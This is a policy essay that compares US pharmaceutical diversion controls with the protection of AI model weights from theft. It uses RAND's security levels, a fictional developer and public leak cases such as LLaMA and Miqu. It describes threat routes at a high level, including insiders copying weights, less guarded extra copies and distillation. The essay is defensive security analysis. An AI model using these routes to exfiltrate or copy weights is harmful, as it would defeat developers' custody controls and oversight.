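# Lessons from pharmaceutical diversion control for preventing leaks of model weights

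## Controlled drugs and model weights: the two custody problems

Pharmaceutical diversion control is the set of laws and routines a country uses to keep abusable medicines, such as opioid painkillers, within a chain of approved holders. Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made drug out of that chain, for example when a burglar robs a pharmacy or a doctor sells prescriptions. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model without its developer. Companies that build frontier models (those at or near the most capable of their time) often have to let several organisations hold that file while keeping it from everyone else. US authorities have run a roughly similar custody system for drugs since 1971.

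### The closed system of distribution

The American system rests on the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, which restricts the making, holding and sale of drugs with a potential for abuse. Its main requirement is that manufacturers, wholesale distributors, hospitals, pharmacies, doctors and researchers register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), controlled drugs may lawfully pass only among these registrants. This arrangement is called a closed system of distribution. The Justice Department inspector general's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (DOJ OIG, 2019) defines diversion as any transaction outside that system.

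The Act sorts controlled substances into five schedules, based on whether they have an accepted medical use and how likely they are to be abused or cause dependence. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, have no accepted medical use, so doctors may not prescribe them. Schedule II contains the most dangerous drugs that doctors can prescribe, including morphine, fentanyl and oxycodone. The risk decreases through Schedule III, which includes ketamine, Schedule IV, which includes the tranquilliser alprazolam, and Schedule V, which includes cough mixtures with a little codeine.

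Most registrants are at the far end of the supply chain. In its slides, DEA (2019) counted 1,805,073 registrants, of whom 1,696,971, or 94%, were doctors and other practitioners. The Justice Department's budget summary for fiscal 2027 puts the total above 2 million. The U.S. Code's *Registration of Manufacturers, Distributors, and Dispensers of Controlled Substances* (2023) requires manufacturers and distributors to renew every year, while dispensers may go up to three years. It requires a separate registration for each principal place of business and exempts registrants' employees, the carriers who move the drugs and the patients who take them.

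### One tablet from factory to patient

Before a manufacturer makes a 10-milligram oxycodone tablet, DEA has set a national ceiling on the year's production of oxycodone, and the manufacturer has obtained a quota to buy the raw drug. The manufacturer must then keep the records required by the Code of Federal Regulations' *Records and Reports of Registrants*. For the raw oxycodone, these include the date and quantity of each delivery and the seller's name, address and registration number. For the batch that includes the tablet, they cover the batch number, the amount of drug used, the number of tablets produced, the amount used in quality control, any loss and its cause, and the theoretical and actual yields.

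A wholesale distributor buying a Schedule II drug from its manufacturer must order it on DEA Form 222 or the electronic equivalent. DEA numbers each form and preprints the buyer's name, address and registration number on it. The buyer signs the form, keeps a copy and sends the original to the supplier, then notes on the copy how many containers arrived and when, according to DEA's *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022). The manufacturer and distributor therefore each have a record of the transfer, and an inspector can compare the two. Both companies also report the transfer to ARCOS, DEA's database of drug movements, normally every quarter.

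The pharmacy, which holds a state licence as well as its DEA registration, buys from the distributor on another Form 222. When a patient arrives with a prescription from a registered doctor, the pharmacy records the patient's name and address, the date, the number of tablets and the name or initials of whoever dispensed them. It does not report the sale to ARCOS, whose data cover the drugs only up to the distributor's delivery.

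The patient needs no registration and keeps no record, so nobody tracks whether they swallow the tablet, lose it, or sell it to a neighbour.

Every registrant with records to keep must also count its stock at least every two years. The whole arrangement depends on a sum that a shopkeeper would recognise:

opening stock + receipts − recorded sales, uses and losses = closing stock

If a technician steals thirty tablets, the shelf holds thirty fewer than it should according to the records. Comparing the physical count with the records is called reconciliation, and nearly every other drug control either supplies data for that comparison or responds to its results.

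### What model weights are

A language model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of calculations that turns a prompt into a response, and weights, which are the very long list of numbers used in those calculations. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly as the model processes enormous amounts of data. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research institute RAND (2024), focuses on the weights because they are the product of everything spent on training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

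A thief avoids that expense. To use the stolen weights, he needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights. RAND put the running cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The developer's filters and account bans don't apply to the stolen copy because they operate on the developer's servers. A thief can also study the weights to find the model's weaknesses. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of a criminal using a fraud-detection model's stolen weights to learn how to evade it.

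Frontier models took up terabytes of storage by RAND's 2024 estimate. A model's size is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes that store each one. A trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, so a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars can fit on a portable drive. The weights are at least a definite thing to guard. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the harder case of a lab's technical know-how, which is spread over code, documents and people's heads, and some of which an employee can give away in a short conversation.

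Large developers need more than one copy of a model's weights, although a single copy would be the easiest to protect. RAND lists five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research on the trained model, internal use, the public internet service, and on-premises deployment, where a separate organisation runs the model itself. Backups add more copies, and a service with many users has to load the weights onto many machines at once. RAND includes extra, less well guarded copies among the ways a thief could get the weights, and warns that one such copy can undo otherwise thorough security.

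Nobody can recall stolen model weights, because every copy works as well as the original, the holder can make another within hours, and nobody can verify a promise to delete them. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked irreversibly.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades protection by the attacker it can withstand, on a scale from SL1 to SL5:

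- **SL1** can likely stop amateurs and hackers who attack at random.
- **SL2** can likely stop most professional hackers who strike opportunistically, with moderate effort.
- **SL3** can likely stop criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4** can likely stop most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5** could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

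RAND qualifies its claims about what each security level (SL) can stop, and is less confident at the highest levels. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a task force working towards a standard for that level. Labs do not publish their level. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few starting on parts of SL4. RAND's scale covers insiders only from SL3, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. This order would seem odd to people who work in drug control, because pharmacies worry first about employees with keys.

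### An invented developer

Larkfield, a fictional company with invented figures, has one frontier model whose weights fill 1 TB. Copies sit at four sites: two of Larkfield's own data centres, a cloud provider that serves part of its traffic, and a government customer that runs the model on its own machines. Any organisation that holds a copy of the weights is a custodian, so there are three. Under the drug rule that each place of business needs its own registration, they would need four. Larkfield sends its users about 1 TB of responses on an ordinary day, which is about the size of the weights.

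### Where the comparison breaks

If an engineer at the cloud provider copies Larkfield's weights to a private server, the next morning's stock count will find four intact copies at four sites, and the records will balance. SecurityWeek similarly notes that skilled intruders can take weights without altering the original, so the owner may never know. Counting can still find an unauthorized copy on a machine Larkfield can search, but not one that has been moved elsewhere. A developer adapting pharmacy controls therefore has to monitor copying and outbound transfers.

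The two kinds of theft also differ in how much is lost. Harm from diverted drugs grows with the quantity, so inspectors who cut thefts from a thousand bottles to ten have prevented 99% of the loss. If Larkfield stops ninety-nine attempts to steal its weights and the hundredth succeeds, the thief has the whole file. Suppose each of its four sites has a 2% chance of losing the file in a given year, independently of the others (another invented figure). The chance that at least one site loses it is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%, and a leak from any one site is a total loss. A pharmacy chain with the same 2% risk at each shop would have thefts at one shop in fifty each year, on average, and could keep operating.

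Drugs also run out, so a dealer has to come back for more, and an addicted nurse comes back sooner. These repeated thefts leave a pattern that somebody may eventually notice. Someone who steals model weights needs to succeed only once, because the copy does not degrade, though it loses some of its value as newer models overtake it.

The two problems also differ in who steals. The inspector general's 2019 review describes theft and fraud by people in the supply chain, including medical and pharmacy staff, and "doctor shopping" by patients who visit one doctor after another until one prescribes. US authorities can act against nearly all of them by revoking a registration or prosecuting, but a foreign intelligence service holds no registration to revoke. RAND cites a 2023 statement in which the director of the FBI implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers, and it assumes that capable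 states know of unreported software flaws. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, adds that AI models will increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. Experience with pharmacies is therefore most useful against the insiders SL3 is meant to stop, and much less useful against the states that SL4 and SL5 address.

The developer has an advantage because most customers do not need to hold the weights, whereas a tablet has to reach the patient. The drug system therefore needs well over a million registrants at the patient's end of the chain. Larkfield's ordinary customers receive only responses, and RAND observes that most uses do not require free read access to the full weight file. Customers can still train an imitation on those responses, a method called distillation, which RAND includes among the ways to steal a model. But a chain with four sites is far easier to supervise than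 one with two million registrants.

### Where it holds

The two custody problems are most alike in the risk from insiders. The statute lets a registrant's employees handle drugs without registering, as long as they act in the usual course of their work, so a technician who steals drugs usually had lawful possession of them first. Larkfield's engineers likewise start with authorized access to the weights. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access, among other things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

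Both owners also depend on organizations they do not run to safeguard the drugs or weights. A manufacturer's tablets go to pharmacies whose staff it does not employ. Larkfield's security team cannot discipline the government customer's staff, and it sees the customer's access logs only if the contract provides for that.

Controlled drugs and model weights both have to stay available to users. DEA's manual requires the agency to prevent diversion while maintaining an "adequate and uninterrupted" supply for medicine and research. RAND likewise treats constant online availability as a constraint on how far a commercial developer can isolate its model. Larkfield would be safer if it deleted the cloud copy, but that would hurt the users who rely on it. DEA faces a similar choice when it sets the oxycodone quota. According to a 2003 report, its officials told congressional auditors that it was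 hard to find a level that met medical need while limiting abuse.

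## Where drugs and weights leak, and how often

Larkfield has four sites to protect and not enough money to guard them all equally, so it needs to know which one the weights are most likely to leak from. Drug regulators have collected figures for decades on where drugs are diverted. These figures range from almost nothing to billions of pills, mostly because each counts something different at a different point in the supply chain.

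### International trade

Official figures for diversion are lowest where drugs cross borders. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors the three UN drug treaties. A United Nations summary of its report for 2025 says that diversion of lawfully made narcotic drugs into illicit markets is "very low" and that diversion of psychotropic substances, a treaty category that covers many tranquillisers and stimulants, has "virtually stopped".

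The Board compares estimates and statistics that governments send it, so it can spot a discrepancy if one country reports exporting a tonne of morphine and the other reports receiving 900 kilograms. That makes "very low" believable for bulk shipments. But these comparisons can't be used to detect diversion after the drugs arrive, because a doctor who sells oxycodone prescriptions for cash doesn't change either country's trade figures.

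Traffickers also have little reason to rob a shipment of finished medicine when they can buy the ingredients. Mishra (2026) reports in *UN drug alert stops shipment* that authorities used INCB's system for announcing exports in advance to stop three tons of a chemical used in making fentanyl, enough for up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. Because the chemical is an ingredient, this case does not contradict the low figure for medicines.

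### Thefts that somebody reports

In the United States, DEA registrants must report stolen and lost drugs on Form 106. The most useful breakdown of these reports by stage of the supply chain is old, covering 2000 to 2003. *Drug Crime Is a Source of Abused Pain Medications in the United States* (Joranson and Gilson, 2005) collected the reports from 22 eastern states, home to 53% of the US population. It counted 12,894 incidents and almost 28 million missing dosage units (single tablets, capsules or similar). Pharmacies accounted for 89.3% of the incidents, and doctors, manufacturers, distributors and addiction treatment programmes accounted for the rest.

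Pharmacies account for the largest share of incidents partly because there are so many of them. This share is based on the number of incidents rather than the number of pills lost, and more pills can be lost in one warehouse robbery than in a hundred pharmacy robberies.

The reports cover both crimes and accidents. DEA (2025) lists employee theft, losses in transit and packaging discrepancies among the types that registrants can enter, so the total can include both a bottle that a courier crushed and one that a technician stole. DEA's *Pharmacy Burglary and Armed Robbery Theft Reports of Controlled Substances*, which covers January 2020 to July 2024, warns that a reported theft or loss does not necessarily mean illicit use. Pharmacies also don't have to tell DEA if the police later recover the drugs. These features inflate the count. But the count also omits thefts that nobody notices, and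 managers who steal drugs have a reason not to report the theft. The undercount is probably larger than the overcount, but it is unclear by how much.

### Supply that stayed lawful on paper

Thefts were a small part of the American opioid problem in the 2000s. The evidence comes from ARCOS, DEA's sales database. The Washington Post and the owner of a West Virginia newspaper won the release of its detailed records in court, and in July 2019 the Post reported that companies had shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills across the country from 2006 to 2012. That is nearly 11 billion pills a year, or about 35 for every resident.

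Joranson and Gilson counted 28 million units stolen over four years in states with 53% of the population. That works out to about 13 million a year nationally, or around 0.1% of the 11 billion pills in the Post's count. The comparison is crude because the years do not overlap, and the theft reports cover every controlled drug while the Post's count covers two. Counting every drug on both sides would lower the share. Even if registrants had missed nine thefts out of ten, stolen pills would have equaled about 1% of the lawful trade in the two opioids.

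The lawful trade included pill mills, which are clinics or pharmacies that supply controlled drugs to nearly anyone who pays, with little or no medical examination. Eric Eyre of the Charleston Gazette-Mail reported in 2016 that distributors had sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills in two years to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of 392 people. That is more than 11,000 pills a year per resident, so the pharmacy clearly drew customers from far beyond the town. A registered distributor sold to a registered pharmacy, which filled prescriptions that doctors had signed, so a stock count could have found no pills missing.

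Florida's pain clinics dispensed drugs themselves, without a separate pharmacy. Johnson, Paulozzi, Porucznik and colleagues (2014), in *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes*, reported that 98 of the 100 US doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices in 2010 were in Florida. The state then made pain clinics register, and in 2011 it barred doctors from dispensing the stronger controlled drugs from their offices. Oxycodone deaths fell by about half between 2010 and 2012. Police raids and a new prescription database came in the same period, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the dispensing ban. But a fall that steep is hard to explain unless much of the lethal supply had been coming from licensed premises.

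The sales data cannot show which pills were diverted, because a cancer patient's tablets look the same in the data as a dealer's. Stimulants, such as those for attention deficit disorder, are one example. According to DEA's 2025 slides, sales in 2024 averaged 12 dosage units per person nationally and 22 in New Hampshire. The higher figure might reflect more diagnosis, looser prescribing, a longer history of treating the disorder with drugs, or diversion, and an investigator would have to visit to find out.

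Theft and supplying pill mills are different failures and need different remedies. Locks, counts and staff checks work against theft, but they do nothing against a pill mill, because the fault lies in the decision to supply it.

### Hospitals, and the one-in-ten estimate

Nobody has a reliable national estimate of how much medication hospital staff divert. Articles about diversion so often say that 10% to 15% of health workers misuse drugs that readers can mistake this figure for a theft rate.

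In an often-cited review article in a critical care journal, *Impaired Healthcare Professional*, Baldisseri (2007) claims that roughly 10% to 15% of health professionals will misuse drugs or alcohol at some point in their careers. Baldisseri adds that their rates of abuse and dependence resemble those of the general population. The 10% to 15% figure doesn't measure diversion, because it includes alcohol, covers a whole career, and counts drugs from any source. It also leaves out workers who steal drugs to sell but don't misuse drugs or alcohol themselves.

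Surveys of health workers come a little closer to measuring diversion. *Prevalence of Substance Use Among US Physicians* (Hughes, Brandenburg, Baldwin and colleagues, 1992) reports an anonymous survey of 9,600 doctors, 59% of whom replied. Doctors were less likely than the public to have used illegal drugs in the past year, but more likely to have taken milder opiates and tranquillisers, mainly to treat themselves. This points to easy access as the cause. But the survey still measures use, and a doctor who writes himself a prescription has not stolen from the hospital. The 10% to 15% figure is therefore not a sound estimate of diversion, and no survey offers a replacement. The true rate could be well below it in any one year.

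Infection investigations give better evidence that hospital records miss thefts. *Outbreaks of Infections Associated With Drug Diversion by US Health Care Personnel* (Schaefer and Perz, 2014) describes six outbreaks over about ten years. In four of them, staff who carried hepatitis C had tampered with syringes or vials of fentanyl, and 84 patients caught the virus. In the other two, staff had tampered with opioids in patients' infusion pumps, and 34 people developed bacterial bloodstream infections. Nearly 30,000 patients were potentially exposed.

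David Kwiatkowski, a technician who worked in hospitals in several states, stole syringes of fentanyl, injected himself, refilled them with saline and put them back, so the syringe count stayed correct. New Hampshire investigators caught him in 2012 only because patients at one hospital had fallen ill with the same strain of hepatitis C. The six outbreaks don't show how common this kind of theft is, since an uninfected thief who did the same would leave no cluster of patients. The cases matter to Larkfield because they are the closest drug equivalent to the theft of a file, where something has been stolen but the inventory still matches the records.

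### Patients' homes

The best evidence on the end of the supply chain comes from people who misuse painkillers. The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) asks them in a yearly household survey where they got their most recent ones. In the 2024 survey, as reported in Filter's *SAMHSA’s National Drug Use Survey Continues to Be Weird About Fentanyl*, 43.7% named a health care provider, clinic, hospital or pharmacy, 49.9% named a friend, relative, dealer or stranger, and 6.4% got them some other way.

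These shares are easy to misread because the first group includes people who misuse drugs that were never diverted. Someone who takes twice the prescribed dose of her own tablets is counted there, although no tablet has left lawful hands and the closed system has worked as Congress designed it. The second group is a better guide to diversion, but its members may not know where a relative's pills came from, and a dealer's "oxycodone" may be a counterfeit that was not made in a licensed factory.

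An older edition, SAMHSA (2017), separates gifts from purchases. It combined the surveys for 2013 and 2014, when an average of 10.7 million people a year misused prescription painkillers. Of these, 50.5% had most recently got them free from a friend or relative, and 22.1% from one doctor. Comparing the two editions can't show whether doctors have since become a bigger source and friends a smaller one, because SAMHSA widened its definition of misuse in 2015 to include people who overuse their own prescriptions, which by itself raises the doctors' share. The answer categories also differ. SAMHSA also warns in its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* against combining the newest data with anything from 2020 or earlier.

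The survey covers civilians aged 12 or over who live outside institutions, so it leaves out prisoners. Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* reports that the 2025 edition, published in July 2026, had 60,447 completed interviews, down from around 70,000 in recent years. Because the survey counts people rather than pills, a teenager who tried one of her grandmother's tablets counts the same as a man who takes thirty a day, and he may well have a different supplier.

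Surgical patients often have leftover opioids at home that they could give away. *Prescription Opioid Analgesics Commonly Unused After Surgery* (Bicket et al., 2017) reviewed six studies covering 810 patients and found that 67% to 92% of patients had opioids left over and 42% to 71% of the tablets went unused. The patients are few and the operations varied, but even the low end of the range means that surgeons were sending home a large surplus that no registrant would count again.

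### The public record for weights

Only a handful of model weight leaks are on record, and most involved models that were not the best of their time. The owner's confirmation matters in each case, since anyone can post a file and call it stolen.

The first clear theft of a closed commercial model was from NovelAI, a service for generating stories and pictures. Its developer, Anlatan, announced in October 2022 that an intruder had broken into its code repositories. The company's later legal notices leave little doubt that the model was stolen too. In a notice whose accuracy was sworn under penalty of perjury, Anlatan (2022) told GitHub, a site where programmers share code, that a user was distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and listed 23 further copies of the user's repository. An earlier complaint to Google, reproduced in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, refers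 to leaked checkpoint files, which are saved sets of weights. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. NovelAI has since published the weights of its oldest anime model.

Stable Diffusion's weights reportedly appeared on the message board 4chan before their release in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which does not confirm the leak. Since the weights were about to be given away, the developer lost little beyond some control over timing.

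Meta's LLaMA is the best-known leak of model weights. Meta announced the family of language models on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers, judging applications case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan. Meta told The Verge that some people had tried to circumvent its approval process, and defended its release strategy. It did not fully confirm the leak, but it had GitHub remove a tool for downloading the files, which suggests they were genuine. Meta never publicly identified the leaker, who was most likely an approved researcher or someone who had obtained a researcher's download link.

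In drug diversion terms, the LLaMA leak falls between a theft and a pill mill. Meta intentionally gave the weights to strangers based on an application, and once it had approved enough of them, it took only one careless or malicious person to leak the weights.

In January 2024 an unknown user posted a model called "Miqu" that performed unexpectedly well. VentureBeat reported that Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, then wrote that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it. The leaked copy carried a watermark and was quantised, meaning that someone had stored its numbers less precisely to shrink the file. Mensch called it an old model that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". According to The Decoder, Mistral had built it on Meta's Llama 2, and it still beat every language model except GPT-4 on one benchmark.

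The most recent case is at Fireworks AI, which runs and tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October 2026. Later that month, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines and used it to reach customer data. In an updated notice on 9 November, Fireworks said the affected material included "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

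"Incomplete" could describe half-trained models or fragments of finished ones. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a Chinese news report on the notice, takes it to mean the weights of unfinished models. Fireworks has confirmed that intruders reached private weights but has not said publicly whose they were, and there is no sign that a frontier model was among them.

Fireworks held its customers' files but relied on another company to hold them in turn. A customer listing every company that had its files might therefore have named Fireworks and missed the other. Similarly, Larkfield's count of four sites depends on its cloud provider not renting machines from another company.

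Several incidents could be mistaken for weight theft. Fortune (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private chat group had used Anthropic's restricted Mythos model without permission. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's habits to guess where the model was. There is no indication that they copied it. Hugging Face hosts many of the world's open models, but its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) concerns internal datasets and credentials. Distillation requires only a model's responses, not its weights. In September 2026, US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

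As of early December 2026, no developer has publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights.

### What the silence is worth

That sentence is weaker evidence than it sounds. The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks all became known because people who wanted an audience posted the files online for strangers to download. An intelligence service that had Larkfield's weights would run them quietly on its own machines, and the public would find out only if Larkfield noticed the leak and chose to disclose it.

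Developers do not always disclose breaches. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI told its employees in April 2023 but not the public, which learned of the breach more than a year later. The hacker had not reached the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, so no weights were stolen. Developers also need time to find out what an intruder has reached. In its first notice, on 9 October, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had reached model data, according to 杨, and the correction came a month later.

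When nobody has observed an event in *n* years, statisticians put the highest plausible yearly rate at about 3/*n*, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. Suppose ten frontier developers have each operated for three years with no publicly confirmed theft of weights. Over those 30 developer-years, the ceiling on confirmed thefts is 10% a year at each developer. If the public hears of only one theft in five, the ceiling on actual thefts is 50% a year. These inputs are invented, except for the count of zero confirmed thefts, and the ceilings are upper limits, not estimates of the actual rate. But under these assumptions the record cannot rule out a theft every other year at each developer, so it is not a reason to relax.

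Some indirect evidence points the other way. Firms that already had the weights of Claude or GPT would have less need to question those models on an industrial scale, so the distillation campaigns suggest that at least those six firms did not have them. A spy agency might not share stolen weights with its own country's companies, which weakens the inference but does not refute it. Criminals seem content to steal access instead of weights. Fireworks linked its breaches to "LLMjacking", in which thieves hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it. Greig reports that Google's incident responders have seen fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day. A gang that can earn money this way does not need to copy a terabyte of weights or buy the computers to run the model.

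### Where the two chains leak

The table sets the stages side by side. The match is loose, since weights have no wholesalers.

| Stage for drugs | What leaks there | Nearest equivalent for weights | Public cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade | Very little, by INCB's account | Transfers between sites | None confirmed |
| Manufacturers and distributors | Few reported thefts; large lawful sales to pill mills | The developer's own systems | NovelAI |
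| Pharmacies, hospitals and doctors | Most reported thefts; pill mills; tampering by staff | Outside holders of a copy | LLaMA (probably), Mistral, Fireworks' customers |
| Patients' homes | Leftover tablets passed to friends and relatives | Users who receive only responses | No weights; distillation |

Drugs and model weights both leak mostly after they leave the manufacturer or developer. For drugs, several independent kinds of evidence support this. For weights, the evidence is only three or four cases, and these overrepresent leaks from outside the developer, because an employee at a customer who leaks an old model for fun is more likely to be discovered than a state that enters the developer's own network. Larkfield should treat copies held outside the company as a proven weakness and its own data centres as a weakness of unknown size.

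Even a rough estimate of leak risk changes how the developer spends its money. Suppose the security team puts the yearly chance of a leak at 4% for each of the two outside sites and 1% for each of its own two data centres. The chance of a leak from at least one of the four is then 1 − 0.96² × 0.99², or about 9.7%. Withdrawing the two outside copies would cut that to about 2%, while halving the risk at both of its own data centres would only cut it to about 8.8%. If the team believes that a foreign state is already inside its network, securing its own data centres would help more than withdrawing the outside copies, but the public record can't settle whether the team should believe this.

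## Deciding who may hold a copy, how many and how it moves

Larkfield roughly estimates that most of its leak risk is at the two sites that other organisations run. Before paying for better security at those sites, the company can decide whether they should have a copy at all. The DEA makes comparable decisions about drugs through registration, quotas and official order forms.

### Registering the holders

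Each DEA registration covers one kind of business at one location. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, treat activities such as distributing and exporting as independent of each other. A wholesaler with warehouses in Ohio and Texas therefore needs two registrations, and a third if it starts exporting from Texas.

DEA checks applicants in some trades more closely than those in others. According to DOJ OIG, the agency inspected manufacturers, distributors, importers, exporters and addiction treatment programmes before registering them, along with anyone whose earlier registration it had suspended or revoked. It rarely inspected doctors, dentists or pharmacists. Only two DEA field divisions routinely investigated pharmacies that applied, and the others registered any pharmacy with a valid state licence.

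For everyone else, DEA relied on applicants' answers to questions on the application form about past trouble with licences and allegations of misconduct. Several investigators told the inspector general's staff that if a licensed applicant answered no, DEA approved the application without asking the state medical or pharmacy board. One said that some colleagues did not follow up even when an applicant answered yes. A DEA official said that with 1.7 million registrants, the agency could not tell who was lying unless it already had disqualifying information. Even one hour of checking per registrant would take about 940 people a year.

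A registration could also end up with an owner whom DEA had never examined. If a corporation bought a company that owned a pharmacy, and that company still existed legally after the sale, its registration remained valid and nobody had to tell DEA. One DEA manager pointed out that the new owner could then order as much oxycodone as it liked.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the register with other official records in *Controlled Substances* (2016). The report covers about 1.4 million individual registrations as of March 2014. The Social Security Administration could not validate the Social Security numbers on 11,740 of them, and 688 numbers appeared under more than one name or spelling. GAO also found 764 registrants who were potentially ineligible because they were dead, had no state authority to handle controlled drugs, or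 were in prison for a drug felony.

The 764 are only about one registrant in 1,800, and some may never have misused anything. The worry for a custodian of weights is that they stayed on the register because DEA had no process for checking licences or criminal records after the initial registration. It learned of a change only if the registrant or a state reported it. A dead doctor's registration is useful to a forger because the doctor cannot notice the orders.

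DEA later fixed part of this. GAO reports that the agency ordered extra criminal history checks on all new applicants in December 2019, began loading data from state medical boards a year later, and in July 2021 told staff to verify new applicants' Social Security numbers. Staff did not have to check the numbers already on file, and the medical board data do not cover pharmacists, dentists or veterinarians. GAO still marked all five of its recommendations as implemented.

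### Taking a registration away

DEA normally starts a revocation with an order to show cause, which requires the registrant to explain why it should keep its registration. The registrant may keep trading while an administrative law judge hears the case and recommends a decision to the head of the agency. If DEA finds an imminent danger to public health or safety, it can issue an immediate suspension order, which stops the registrant from handling controlled drugs until the case ends. DEA used this power less and less after 2012.

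Even a completed revocation may not last. DOJ OIG found that a registrant could reapply the next day, and that DEA then had to prove it should refuse. An agency lawyer described a doctor who lost his registration for serious misconduct, moved to a state under another field division, and got a new one despite objections from the division that had revoked the old one. In another case, a field division was "worn out" after spending years on the original revocation. DEA also registered a dentist who had a felony conviction and a 25-year history of substance abuse, and who had already surrendered his registration twice. An investigator had asked for an order to stop him, but the agency's lawyers declined because the offences were more than five years old.

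### A list of custodians and named people

Registration transfers to weights better than most drug controls do, because far fewer custodians need registering. Larkfield can approve each custodian for one site and one activity, as the DEA does. Approval for its cloud provider to answer users' requests would then not allow the provider to retrain the model for a client or run a second copy in another building.

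Larkfield should be stricter than DEA about staff. The exemption for registrants' employees in the eCFR makes sense when a dishonest technician can take only a limited number of tablets. But one employee with read access can take all of the weights, and Mistral's old model leaked through a customer's employee. So the list should name people as well as organisations.

A RAND checklist of security controls for AI systems similarly recommends restricting access to weights by role and privilege, storing them on secure servers and never on local devices, and keeping one central inventory of the models in production. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights also urged developers to cut the number of people with access and gather all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. In May 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed two-person approval among its controls on access to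 weights.

Developers publish little about which outsiders hold their model weights. They say more about who may use a restricted model, which requires less trust because users receive only its responses. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's restricted model, remains limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, while Claude Fable 5.1 is generally available. Those partners can ask Mythos to find weaknesses in software, but there is no sign that Anthropic gives them the weights.

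The failures at DEA suggest what else to write into the approvals:

- An approval should lapse when a custodian changes owner or wants to hire another company to host the file, so that Larkfield decides again.
- Names should expire unless somebody renews them, and a custodian should report within a day that a named person has left.
- One office should keep the whole list. An engineer whom the cloud provider dismissed for breaking the rules should not reappear a month later on the government customer's list because a different manager approved it.

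Larkfield will still depend on other people's checks. It cannot investigate the government customer's staff and will probably never see their security clearances, so it has to accept the customer's word, much as the DEA accepts a state licence. That is a reason to keep the number of such customers small.

### How DEA sets a quota

Registration determines who may handle a drug, and quotas limit how much of it can exist. DOJ OIG describes three kinds of quota, all for drugs in Schedules I and II. The aggregate production quota caps how much of a drug all US manufacturers together may make in a calendar year. An individual manufacturing quota is the share of that total allotted to one company that makes the raw drug in bulk. A procurement quota lets a company that makes tablets buy a set amount of the raw drug.

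The national total is supposed to match the country's needs. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) lists those needs as medical, scientific, research and industrial use, lawful exports, and reserve stocks. To estimate them, DEA combines forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sales reports, prescription data bought from a private company, and information from manufacturers applying for quota. It sets the total by weight of the active ingredient, not by number of tablets.

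The agency has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and its head may hold a public hearing before the final order. For 2026, DEA published the proposal on 28 November 2025, closed comments on 15 December after receiving 5,044 of them, and issued the final order on 5 January. DEA's list of notices shows that it was still changing the totals in November 2026. A final order on 10 November raised or lowered the 2026 figures for amphetamine, methylphenidate and hydromorphone under a provision meant for shortages, and DEA proposed further adjustments on 25 November.

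### Why the oxycodone quota did not hold back oxycodone

The quota for oxycodone more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2013, from 34,482 to 153,750 kilograms, according to DOJ OIG. The 2013 quota was enough for more than 15 billion 10-milligram tablets. DEA had lowered it only slightly by 2016, to 139,150 kilograms. The agency's acting head made the first large cut in 2017, reducing the quotas for most controlled substances by about 25% and the oxycodone quota to 101,500 kilograms, which was still nearly three times the 2002 level.

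These increases came while police were raiding pill mills, and the reason lies in how DEA measured need. A simplified version of the calculation makes it plain:

next year's quota = this year's sales × (1 + safety margin)

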